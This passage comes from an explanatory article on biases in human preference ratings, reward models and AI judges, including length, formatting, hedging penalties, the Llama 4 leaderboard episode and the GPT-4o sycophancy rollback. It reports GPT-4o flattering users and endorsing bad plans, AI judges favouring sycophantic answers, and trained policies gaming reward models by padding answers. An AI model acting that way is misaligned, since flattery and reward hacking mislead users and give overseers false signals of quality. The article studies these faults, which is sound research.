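Confident answers therefore did better on Reddit and worse in PRISM, where raters had been encouraged to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the reward model on conflicting preferences about tone. The result for HH-RLHF is harder to interpret because the feature combines admitting uncertainty with dodging the question. Raters may have wanted some kind of answer without objecting to honest uncertainty. A reward model could still learn to penalise both, which is why Movva and colleagues flag this feature as a risk.

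A coefficient can be badly misleading about what raters value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Judging from the conversations, this was probably because nobody had asked about sustainability. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

Averages also don't show disagreement among raters. Using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists lowered an answer's chances of being preferred by 48 points, more than any other feature in Community Alignment, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. They also compared the features with reasons some raters had written. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. This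 is moderately good evidence that the features correspond to something raters noticed.

However, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, because correctness may decide those comparisons and embeddings probably don't capture it. So their results can't show whether raters prefer good style to correct content, which is what we'd most like to know about the bread rater.

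*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Junlong Li and colleagues, 2024) describes answers from real chatbot conversations by a long list of properties, including errors, and compares how much weight people and 32 language models gave each property. People were less sensitive to errors than the strongest models. They favoured answers that supported their stance and clearly disliked it when a chatbot admitted its limits. Agreement with the user thus acts as a cue alongside confidence, and the person who wrote the question can spot it immediately.

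Length doesn't always dominate. Oprea and Bâra gave their reward models four measurements in addition to the text of HH-RLHF: length, toxicity, whether the answer refused the request, and how closely it resembled the prompt. The best model reached 0.84, compared with less than 0.74 on text alone. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and most of the influence came from combinations. For example, raters may judge a long refusal differently from a long explanation.

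### Padding or information?

Zhengyu Hu, Linxin Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 public preference datasets for *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* and found that winning answers were generally longer than losing ones. They argue that length is only a surface feature of what people respond to, and divide the quality a judge perceives into two parts. *Desirability* covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. *Information mass* is how much information the answer contains, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard it would be to predict the answer's words from the question. Repeating a paragraph doubles its length but adds almost no entropy, because the second copy can be predicted from the first.

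To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 805 requests in various ways and then judge each result against its ordinary answer. Answers lost more often than they won when they repeated the ordinary answer three times or were of ordinary length but filled with broad, unrelated detail. They won more often when GPT-4 was asked to be comprehensive and lost when it was asked to be brief. GPT-4's judgments therefore depended on more than word count.

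This distinction is useful, but entropy doesn't measure truth. An invented figure for the humidity of a bread box is at least as hard to predict as a correct one. In Hu and colleagues' terms, inventing the figure lowers the answer's desirability without changing its information mass. A hurried rater will notice the added detail but probably not the lost desirability. Similarly, Wu and Aji (2025) found in *Style Over Substance* that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

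Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge three kinds of GPT-4 answer, first against the usual reference answers, which average 363 words, and then against references of similar length. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for more information as well as sound reasoning. The last column uses a correction from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which fits a regression to GPT-4's judgments to predict what they would have been at equal length.

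| Answers | People, usual reference | People, similar length | GPT-4, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

Matching lengths removed about half of the detailed answers' lead and nearly tripled the concise answers' win rate, so length, or something that comes with it, accounted for much of the original result. The concise answers still lost 70% of the time, possibly because the matching was coarse. Hu and colleagues sorted references into bands 200 words wide, so an answer of 50 words could be compared with one of 190 words.

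Hu and colleagues conclude from these figures that the regression is unreliable, because its results differ so much from the human verdicts in the first column. But the regression estimates what would happen if the answers were the same length, so the fair comparison is with the second column. Its errors there are 6, 2 and 10 points, which is not excellent but far better than the 24 points they report for the concise answers.

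Dubois and colleagues corrected GPT-4's verdicts for answer length, which raised their rank correlation with the public votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Nobody had corrected the votes for length, so GPT-4 had probably been giving length more weight than the voters did.

To separate padding from substance in a dataset of human choices, one could count the correct and useful facts in each answer and add the count to the regression. If length still predicted the choice, raters would seem to be rewarding the extra words. But an imperfect count leaves length as a partial proxy for useful facts. Suppose raters value only useful facts, and the number of facts correlates with length at 0.6. Without a count, a regression on the raters' valuations gives length a weight of 0.6. A perfect count would reduce this to zero. If errors make up 30% of the variance in the count, the weight falls only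 to 0.24, and we'd wrongly conclude that the raters liked padding.

Developers could avoid this with an experiment in which they prepare pairs of answers with identical facts at two lengths, much as Wood and colleagues did with arguments, and have raters choose between them. This costs more than running a regression on choices a company already has, which is probably why regressions are much more common.

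### Whether ratings record a preference at all

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to recover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to doubt this for many of the questions that developers ask. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers so different that they might have been guessing. Other people have reasons for their answers but form them on the spot from whatever stands out, and would form them differently another day.

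Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently raters answered in two datasets and removed the least consistent raters. In ratings of how harmful prompts were, removing them flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, much like raters who habitually pick longer answers. If they had only added noise around the same opinions, removing them should have left the averages nearly unchanged.

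Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with judgments about values, such as political neutrality or emotional support. They expect preferences to be fairly stable when one answer is clearly better.

Checking whether raters repeat their choices is also a poor way to detect reliance on one cue. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice next month and pass, while a conscientious rater weighing two close answers may choose differently the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar problem with raters who always take "helpful" to mean "informative". A better check for length would be to reword one answer at greater length, keeping the content the same, and see whether the rater switches. This would fit naturally under consistency across equivalent wordings, which is one of the tests they list.

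### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Public votes provide much larger samples than most paid rating projects. On Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023, visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site then reveals the names. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which estimates a single strength score for each AI model.

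In August 2024 users were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to answer by adding style to the model:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and the d terms are differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the values for the two answers, and is then divided by its standard deviation. Before that division, answers of 300 and 100 words give 0.5, while answers of 1,100 and 900 words give 0.1, so a 200-word difference counts for less when both answers are long.

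The fit produced these coefficients:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of the time. A model that always had this advantage would gain about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, enough to pass several other models. Controlling for length reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

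With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Estimating a separate strength for each model makes this stronger evidence than a plain regression on length. A strong model that always writes long answers doesn't raise the length coefficient, since its strength already accounts for its wins. The coefficient depends on whether a model does better than usual against the same opponent when its answer is longer than usual. It still doesn't isolate padding, because a model may write more on subjects it knows more about. In that case, the correction removes credit for knowledge.

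Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate on the same site by 19 points at equal length. The site, now called Arena, describes the effects of formatting as secondary to length. Movva and colleagues did not control for which model wrote each answer, so if stronger models also used more formatting, the models' strength accounts for some of the 19 points. They also used later votes and left out questions with objective answers, where formatting may matter less, so the two results could differ without contradicting each other.

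In 2025 the site made style control the default for its text ranking, so visitors now have to switch it off to see the uncorrected order. Style control still left out other cues. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and added emoji count and positivity of tone to the regression. They acknowledge that positive answers may also be better in ways the regression doesn't measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard from 2025 that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, since people may prefer the answer that arrives first.

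No list of style features covers everything a developer might not want to reward. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chances of winning more than any other feature, by 31 percentage points, and Movva and colleagues found that many of the refused requests were toxic. When they reversed the votes against refusing toxic requests and recalculated the ranking, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

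### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Developers can tune a model to climb a public ranking. On 5 April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that an experimental chat version of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, putting it in second place. A note to Meta's chart described this version, which was not the one people could download, as "optimized for conversationality". Users soon noticed that it wrote longer, chattier answers full of emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. It also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

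Under style control, Meta's experimental version ranked fifth instead of second, so by the site's own estimate length and Markdown formatting explain only three of the thirty places between the two versions. Tone and emoji, which style control didn't include at the time, may explain much of the rest. But the two versions were also trained differently, and nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between them. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the usual conclusion that Meta reached second place through emoji and extra words.

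Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. This is best-of-n selection with public votes in place of a reward model. Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high.

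### The GPT-4o rollback

Later that month, the same kind of feedback caused problems in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, the default model at the time. Users posted conversations in which it flattered them, endorsed bad plans and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Sycophancy here means pleasing the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own good.

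According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

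OpenAI wrote that it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is plausible and fits Li and colleagues' finding that people favour answers that support their own stance. But OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. The episode is also weak evidence about raters who compare two answers, because someone who gives a thumbs up or down sees one answer and usually knows only whether it was pleasant to read.

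The user trial couldn't have settled the matter either, because it measured whether people liked the new model, and the update had partly trained the model to be liked.

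## Tests of trained reward models

Researchers can test a reward model much more directly than a human rater, because it will score any text as often as they like. They can cut the six paragraphs about storing bread to two sentences with the same advice and see how far the score falls. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. If their scores differ, that feature must have caused the difference, whereas a regression on collected ratings shows only that a feature is correlated with raters' choices.

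In practice, nobody can change only one feature of a text. Shortening an answer usually removes some content, and adding technical terms may make it longer. Most studies use a language model to rewrite the answers, which may also smooth out the prose. A reward model could then score the new version higher because it reads more smoothly.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) controlled for the polish that rewriting adds by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. GPT-4o first strengthened a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two versions and left out the original, so both texts showed the effects of GPT-4o's rewriting.

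### Five features

They built 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (language that validates the user's view) and vagueness (many general statements instead of a few specific ones). Most questions were real ones from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy pairs used questions in which the user states an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness pairs used questions about research on language processing.

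Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs from the AI developer Skywork, scored the test pairs. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. Crowdworkers did this for all but the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because the questions required expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the models scored the version with the feature higher, and how often the models' choice differed from the human majority.

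| Feature | Models favoured it | People favoured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

A reward model's preference for a feature is an error only where people don't share it, so a test needs human judgments to find the errors. The models' strongest preference in the table is for structure, but people liked the structured versions too. The models disagreed with them in fewer than one pair in six, the lowest rate for any feature. The models showed almost no overall preference about jargon, yet they disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, as they did for vagueness.

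The models favoured jargon too often, and they were also no better than chance at picking out the pairs in which people preferred it. They favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people did in 20.9%, so the two had to disagree in at least 26.6%. If the models had picked their 47.5% at random, they would have disagreed with people in about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed in more than 50%.

The right style for an answer often depends on the request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models account for this. They collected four answers to the same question in different styles and wrote a new request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always favors the same style would choose the same answer every time and be right for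 exactly a quarter of the requests. The best of 24 reward models was right for 49%. Language models wrote and checked most of this material, and people inspected a fifth of it, so some of the "right" answers may be debatable. Even so, a score of 49% means the best model has learned only part of what makes a style suitable.

### How reliable is the human side?

People's votes were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when all three people chose the same version and 2/3 when one dissented, so three people choosing at random between the two versions would average 0.75. The score was 0.72 on the length pairs and 0.86 on the vagueness pairs. Participants could also call a tie, which lowers the average expected from chance, but they evidently agreed very little about which answers deserved to be longer. As a group, they still leaned clearly toward the shorter versions.

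A reward model therefore can't be expected to match the majority on length in every pair. Even one that always chose the shorter version would have disagreed with the majority in a third of the pairs. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is more informative than disagreement on single pairs, because random errors by individual voters can't easily produce a gap that large.

The pairs weren't perfectly controlled either. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short version lists three benefits of exercise. The long version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. Their example of a vague answer uses labelled headings, while the specific one is in prose. The models' apparent preference for vague answers may therefore be partly a preference for structure.

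### Did the training data teach these preferences?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it had been labeled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They treat these labels as human choices and conclude that the models turned mild imbalances into strong preferences. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices in the rewritten pairs and at −0.12 with people's.

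The percentages don't show this amplification as clearly as they seem to, because 89.5% of pairs is not comparable with 65.5% of raters' choices. Counting which version the reward model scored higher ignores the size of the difference. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points to every list. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then predicts that 52.5% of raters will prefer the list when everything else is equal, but the list gets the higher score in 100% of such pairs. A majority vote among three people also exaggerates a small preference, though less.

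The models may not have amplified a preference for jargon. Answers with jargon won slightly more than half of the training pairs, and the models favoured them in slightly less than half of the test pairs. The people in the test chose them only a fifth of the time. This may be because experts' answers in ordinary data contain more jargon and are also better, while GPT-4o's rewriting added jargon without the expertise. Jargon would then have been a useful cue in the training data but not in the test. Or perhaps the results differ because different people labelled the two sets.

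The models favoured vague answers in about 61% of pairs, a preference that is harder to trace to the labels. Vagueness had about the same relationship to winning in the training data as to people's votes in the test, but people favoured vague answers much less often than the models did. So the imbalance in the labels doesn't explain the models' preference.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

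Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the models on counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the models on the original winner paired with the altered loser. Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature were enough to change the scores noticeably. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

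| Feature | Models favour it | Models disagree with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. With 100 pairs per feature, the other three changes could easily be due to chance.

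This pattern makes sense because the altered answer always loses in the new pairs, so the model learns that the feature is bad, whatever people think of it. That helps with vagueness, which the models had scored too highly. It doesn't help with structure, where the models already matched people, or with sycophancy, which they already favoured slightly less often than people did. On length, the models moved about halfway toward people's overall preference for shorter answers but hardly improved at identifying which answers should be short.

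### Length with correctness held fixed

Researchers can lengthen a math solution without changing whether it is correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small language model attempt each of a set of grade-school problems 100 times. They kept one right and one wrong solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The model then padded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the right solution above the wrong one as often after the padding as before.

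| Reward model | Short right solution wins | Long right solution wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, performed at about chance when the solutions were of similar length. It reached 83.7% in the last column because Fein and colleagues had padded the correct solutions. If they had padded the wrong ones instead, DeBERTa would presumably have rated those higher.

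The four newer models were much better at recognising a correct solution, but did worse when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, so a high score on such tests doesn't rule out the problem.

A reward model can reasonably give padded solutions lower scores, since most people would rather read 171 words than 477 about a school problem. It is at fault when it scores a wrong solution above a correct one because the wrong one is shorter, as the AllenAI model did in at least a quarter of the problems. The model that rewrote the solutions to pad them was fairly weak and may have introduced mistakes into some of them, but that wouldn't explain why DeBERTa scored them so highly.

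The same four models still tend to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request. The rank correlation between length and score was between 0.27 and 0.47 for them and 0.61 for DeBERTa. This is consistent with the mathematics result because longer answers in a general collection often contain more, and a good reward model should give them credit for it. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same request, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10. The direction of the newer models' "length bias" therefore depends on the test.

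### Confident and hedged answers

To test the effect of confidence, Fein and colleagues used questions from four test sets and compared plain answers with ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They proposed that a plain right answer should ideally score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Hedging makes a right answer slightly less useful, but a reader is better off if a wrong answer comes with a warning.

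The reward models mostly penalised the hedge whether the answer was right or wrong. These are the figures for Skywork-Llama-8B:

| Test set | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 0.7% | 26.5% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| Questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) | 8.3% | 66.8% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench) | 10.0% | 43.0% |

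In mathematics, the reward models scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one nearly three times out of four. Averaged over all five models and all four test sets, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. On the mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got wrong, it still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one every time. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer and checked which label scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour higher confidence on questions where it could pick out the right answer. The correlation between the favoured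 label and whether the model picked the right answer was 0.35 for the best of the five models and practically zero for DeBERTa.

Earlier work had found the same tendency. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models favour answers that state high confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the human choices in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Their finding fits the lower win rate of uncertain or evasive answers in HH-RLHF and the crowdworkers' leniency toward assertive ones.

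The penalty for hedging probably comes partly from people, but it's unclear how much, because Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge their pairs. Raters who couldn't solve a problem might well choose the confident wrong answer as often as the reward model did, but those who could solve it would have little reason to. On many of these problems, the reward model could tell right from wrong when neither answer was hedged.

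Fein and colleagues tested agreement in a similar way, by having the user suggest an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Skywork-Qwen-8B switched to it 24% of the time, the AllenAI model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. This seems worse than in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, where reward models favored agreeable answers slightly less than people did. But the answers in that test differed in tone, while in this one an answer had to be false to agree with the user, so a reward model can show little bias toward flattery and still favor a false answer that the user suggested.

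### Rules and exceptions

Counterfactual pairs reveal what a finished reward model rewards but not how it learned to. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the learning by training the same small model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. For every pair they calculated

memorisation = P(right choice | trained on this pair) − P(right choice | not trained on it),

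where the right choice is the one the rater made. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the model hardly needed to see the pair, because what it had learned from other pairs already gave the right choice. If they are 0.85 and 0.25, the other pairs taught it to expect the opposite, and it had to learn this one as an exception.

They did this for PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, which together contain almost 200,000 pairs. They kept each rater's choices together so that a model couldn't learn a person's taste from one pair and use it on another. They then described every answer by 84 features and found which ones predicted the two probabilities.

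The models usually predicted the raters' choice without having seen the pair when raters had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but tended to get it right only after training on the pair when raters had chosen the shorter one. In PRISM, the winning answer in the most heavily memorised pairs was typically very short, sometimes a single word. The models also predicted that raters would prefer the answer that did as the user asked, and had to memorise the cases where a rater preferred a refusal.

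This matters for training a policy because nearly everything a policy writes is new to the reward model. The memorised exceptions don't cover these new answers, so the reward model applies the length rule to them. A developer who tests the reward model on its own training pairs will see it do well on those where the shorter answer won, and may conclude that length isn't a problem. Testing on held-out pairs is more informative, but only if the developer looks separately at those where the shorter answer won.

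Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralising, and it's the closest evidence we have that reward models exaggerate a cue that their own raters used. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they compared the models with the raters who supplied the training data. But the same pattern can appear without exaggeration. Suppose that raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else in the text helps to predict their choices. The best forecast for a new pair is then a 60% chance that the longer answer wins. When a pair is held out of training, a model making this forecast gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.6 if the longer answer won and 0.4 if the shorter one did. If training on the pairs raises both probabilities to 0.9, memorisation is 0.3 for pairs won by the longer answer and 0.5 for pairs won by the shorter one, although the model never overstated the raters' preference.

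Proving exaggeration would require comparing the model's predicted probabilities for new pairs of answers with the raters' actual choices. The study instead reports associations between features and memorisation. It also used a model with one billion parameters. A partial repeat with three billion gave very similar results, but the best reward models are larger still and train on different data.

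Other findings suggest that a reward model can learn patterns that no rater had in mind. In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation besides the strength of the rater's preference was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the styles of models whose answers raters usually preferred. In Community Alignment, whether the rater had joined in a second wave of recruitment also mattered. Neither pattern would help much in judging answers from a new model for new users.

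### Faults that AI judges share

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases in both reward models and language models prompted to compare two answers. It found that even strong ones, including Skywork-Llama-8B and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. The prompted models haven't been fitted to any particular group of raters, so if they make the same mistakes as a reward model, the reward model's raters may not be needed to explain those mistakes.

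Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their answer pairs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These judges favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people and slightly less for the reward models. Replacing the reward model with an AI judge would therefore have strengthened the preference for sycophantic answers. The AI judges also differed strongly from people on length and vagueness.

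*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases in cases where people and an AI judge chose differently, instead of starting from a list of suspected ones. It identifies features that distinguish these cases, then changes a feature in cases where people and the judge agreed to see whether the judge's verdict changes. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the search used 1,830 cases in which people had unanimously disagreed with the judge. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, a professional tone 15.4% and jargon 8.3%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts for lists and, in a separate test, 36.6% when the length changed.

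Not every reversal is a mistake, since a list may be clearer, and people might have changed their minds too. A high rate of reversals also doesn't mean that a judge favours long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured the net preference between shorter and expanded answers and found GPT-4o almost neutral. Both results can hold if GPT-4o sometimes switches to the longer answer and sometimes away from it. In the same comparison, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. All of them recognised when a shorter answer was incomplete. They mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose, and this preference affected their verdicts far more than the order of the answers did.

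AI judges are an imperfect control for human influence, because their developers have usually trained them on human preferences at some stage. Both kinds of model could easily have picked up their preference for lists from people, who also preferred lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. The preference for vague answers is less likely to have come from people, since both kinds of model favoured vagueness more than people did and the training labels didn't obviously encourage it.

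The order of answer options can also affect reward models. Fein and colleagues found that when a question listed its possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. It's hard to see how raters comparing ordinary chatbot answers could have taught it this sensitivity to order.

A reward model's performance also depends on the language model from which developers build it. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B are the same size and were trained the same way, but padding lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 8 points and the Qwen model's by 14. The Llama model did worse on false suggestions from users, accepting them 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the Qwen model. More careful raters would not remove differences like these, because both models learned from the same choices.

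## Training experiments: what a policy does with an inherited cue

A reward model may give an answer only a slightly higher score for being longer. Researchers can measure this preference on finished texts, but they can't tell from that measurement how much longer a policy's answers will become. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily. If adding a paragraph is easier than correcting a mistake, even a slight preference for length could account for most of what the policy learns. Researchers therefore have to train a policy and compare its answers with those it wrote before training.

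Some early measurements used simulated raters. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and later fell. For best-of-n, the curve was roughly

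gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain in the worked example of training on length has the same form.

Researchers still use this design. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy's answers every 20 training steps, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a stronger "gold" judge, and treats a large gap between the two scores as a sign of reward hacking. But a gold judge is also a model, so comparing the scores can't show whether the reward hacking began with human raters' shortcuts.

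### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed one cue from the ratings to the policy, using three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions, and Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them after an instruction to be unhelpful, so no person rated them. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

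| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The last row comes from sorting the answers from before and after training by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and comparing average rewards within each band. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

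The 2% estimate is shaky because few of the trained policy's WebGPT answers were as short as the starting model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the answers stayed shorter and 15% of the gain was not due to length, so length still accounted for most of it. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, which may be why other features counted for more there.

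Raters preferred the longer answer in about 56% of pairs, while the policy's reward gain came almost entirely from length. These proportions measure different things, and a reward model can produce this result without exaggerating the raters' preference. The WebGPT reward model picked the raters' choice in only 61.5% of test pairs, and always picking the longer answer would have matched the raters in 55.7%. If a reward model has learned to reward little besides length, a policy can't gain much reward in any other way.

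Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models never became confident about the winner on most training pairs. The pairs they learned confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter one had won. This resembles the memorised exceptions that Verhoeven and colleagues found later.

Balancing the data helped on Stack. Once it was adjusted so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and AI judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, so imbalanced labels can't fully explain it.

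### Length as the only reward

In the same study, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a chosen target length. The table shows how often AI judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
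| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges may have liked longer answers, but they can't have been judging by length alone, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers won less often than answers from the policy trained on length, despite being longer.

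Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer. If so, the added length still improved the answers somewhat. The study shows that the policy learned little from these reward models beyond writing longer answers, but not that the longer answers were worse.

Later work found that reward does not always rise with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the scores of reward models trained on Anthropic's conversations. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A policy trained on such scores should eventually stop gaining from extra words, though possibly only once its answers are much longer than readers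 want. Fein and colleagues also found that some newer reward models give padded mathematics solutions lower scores. It is fair to say that RLHF made answers longer in the 2023 experiments, but how far this holds for another model depends on the reward model.

### How little biased data it takes

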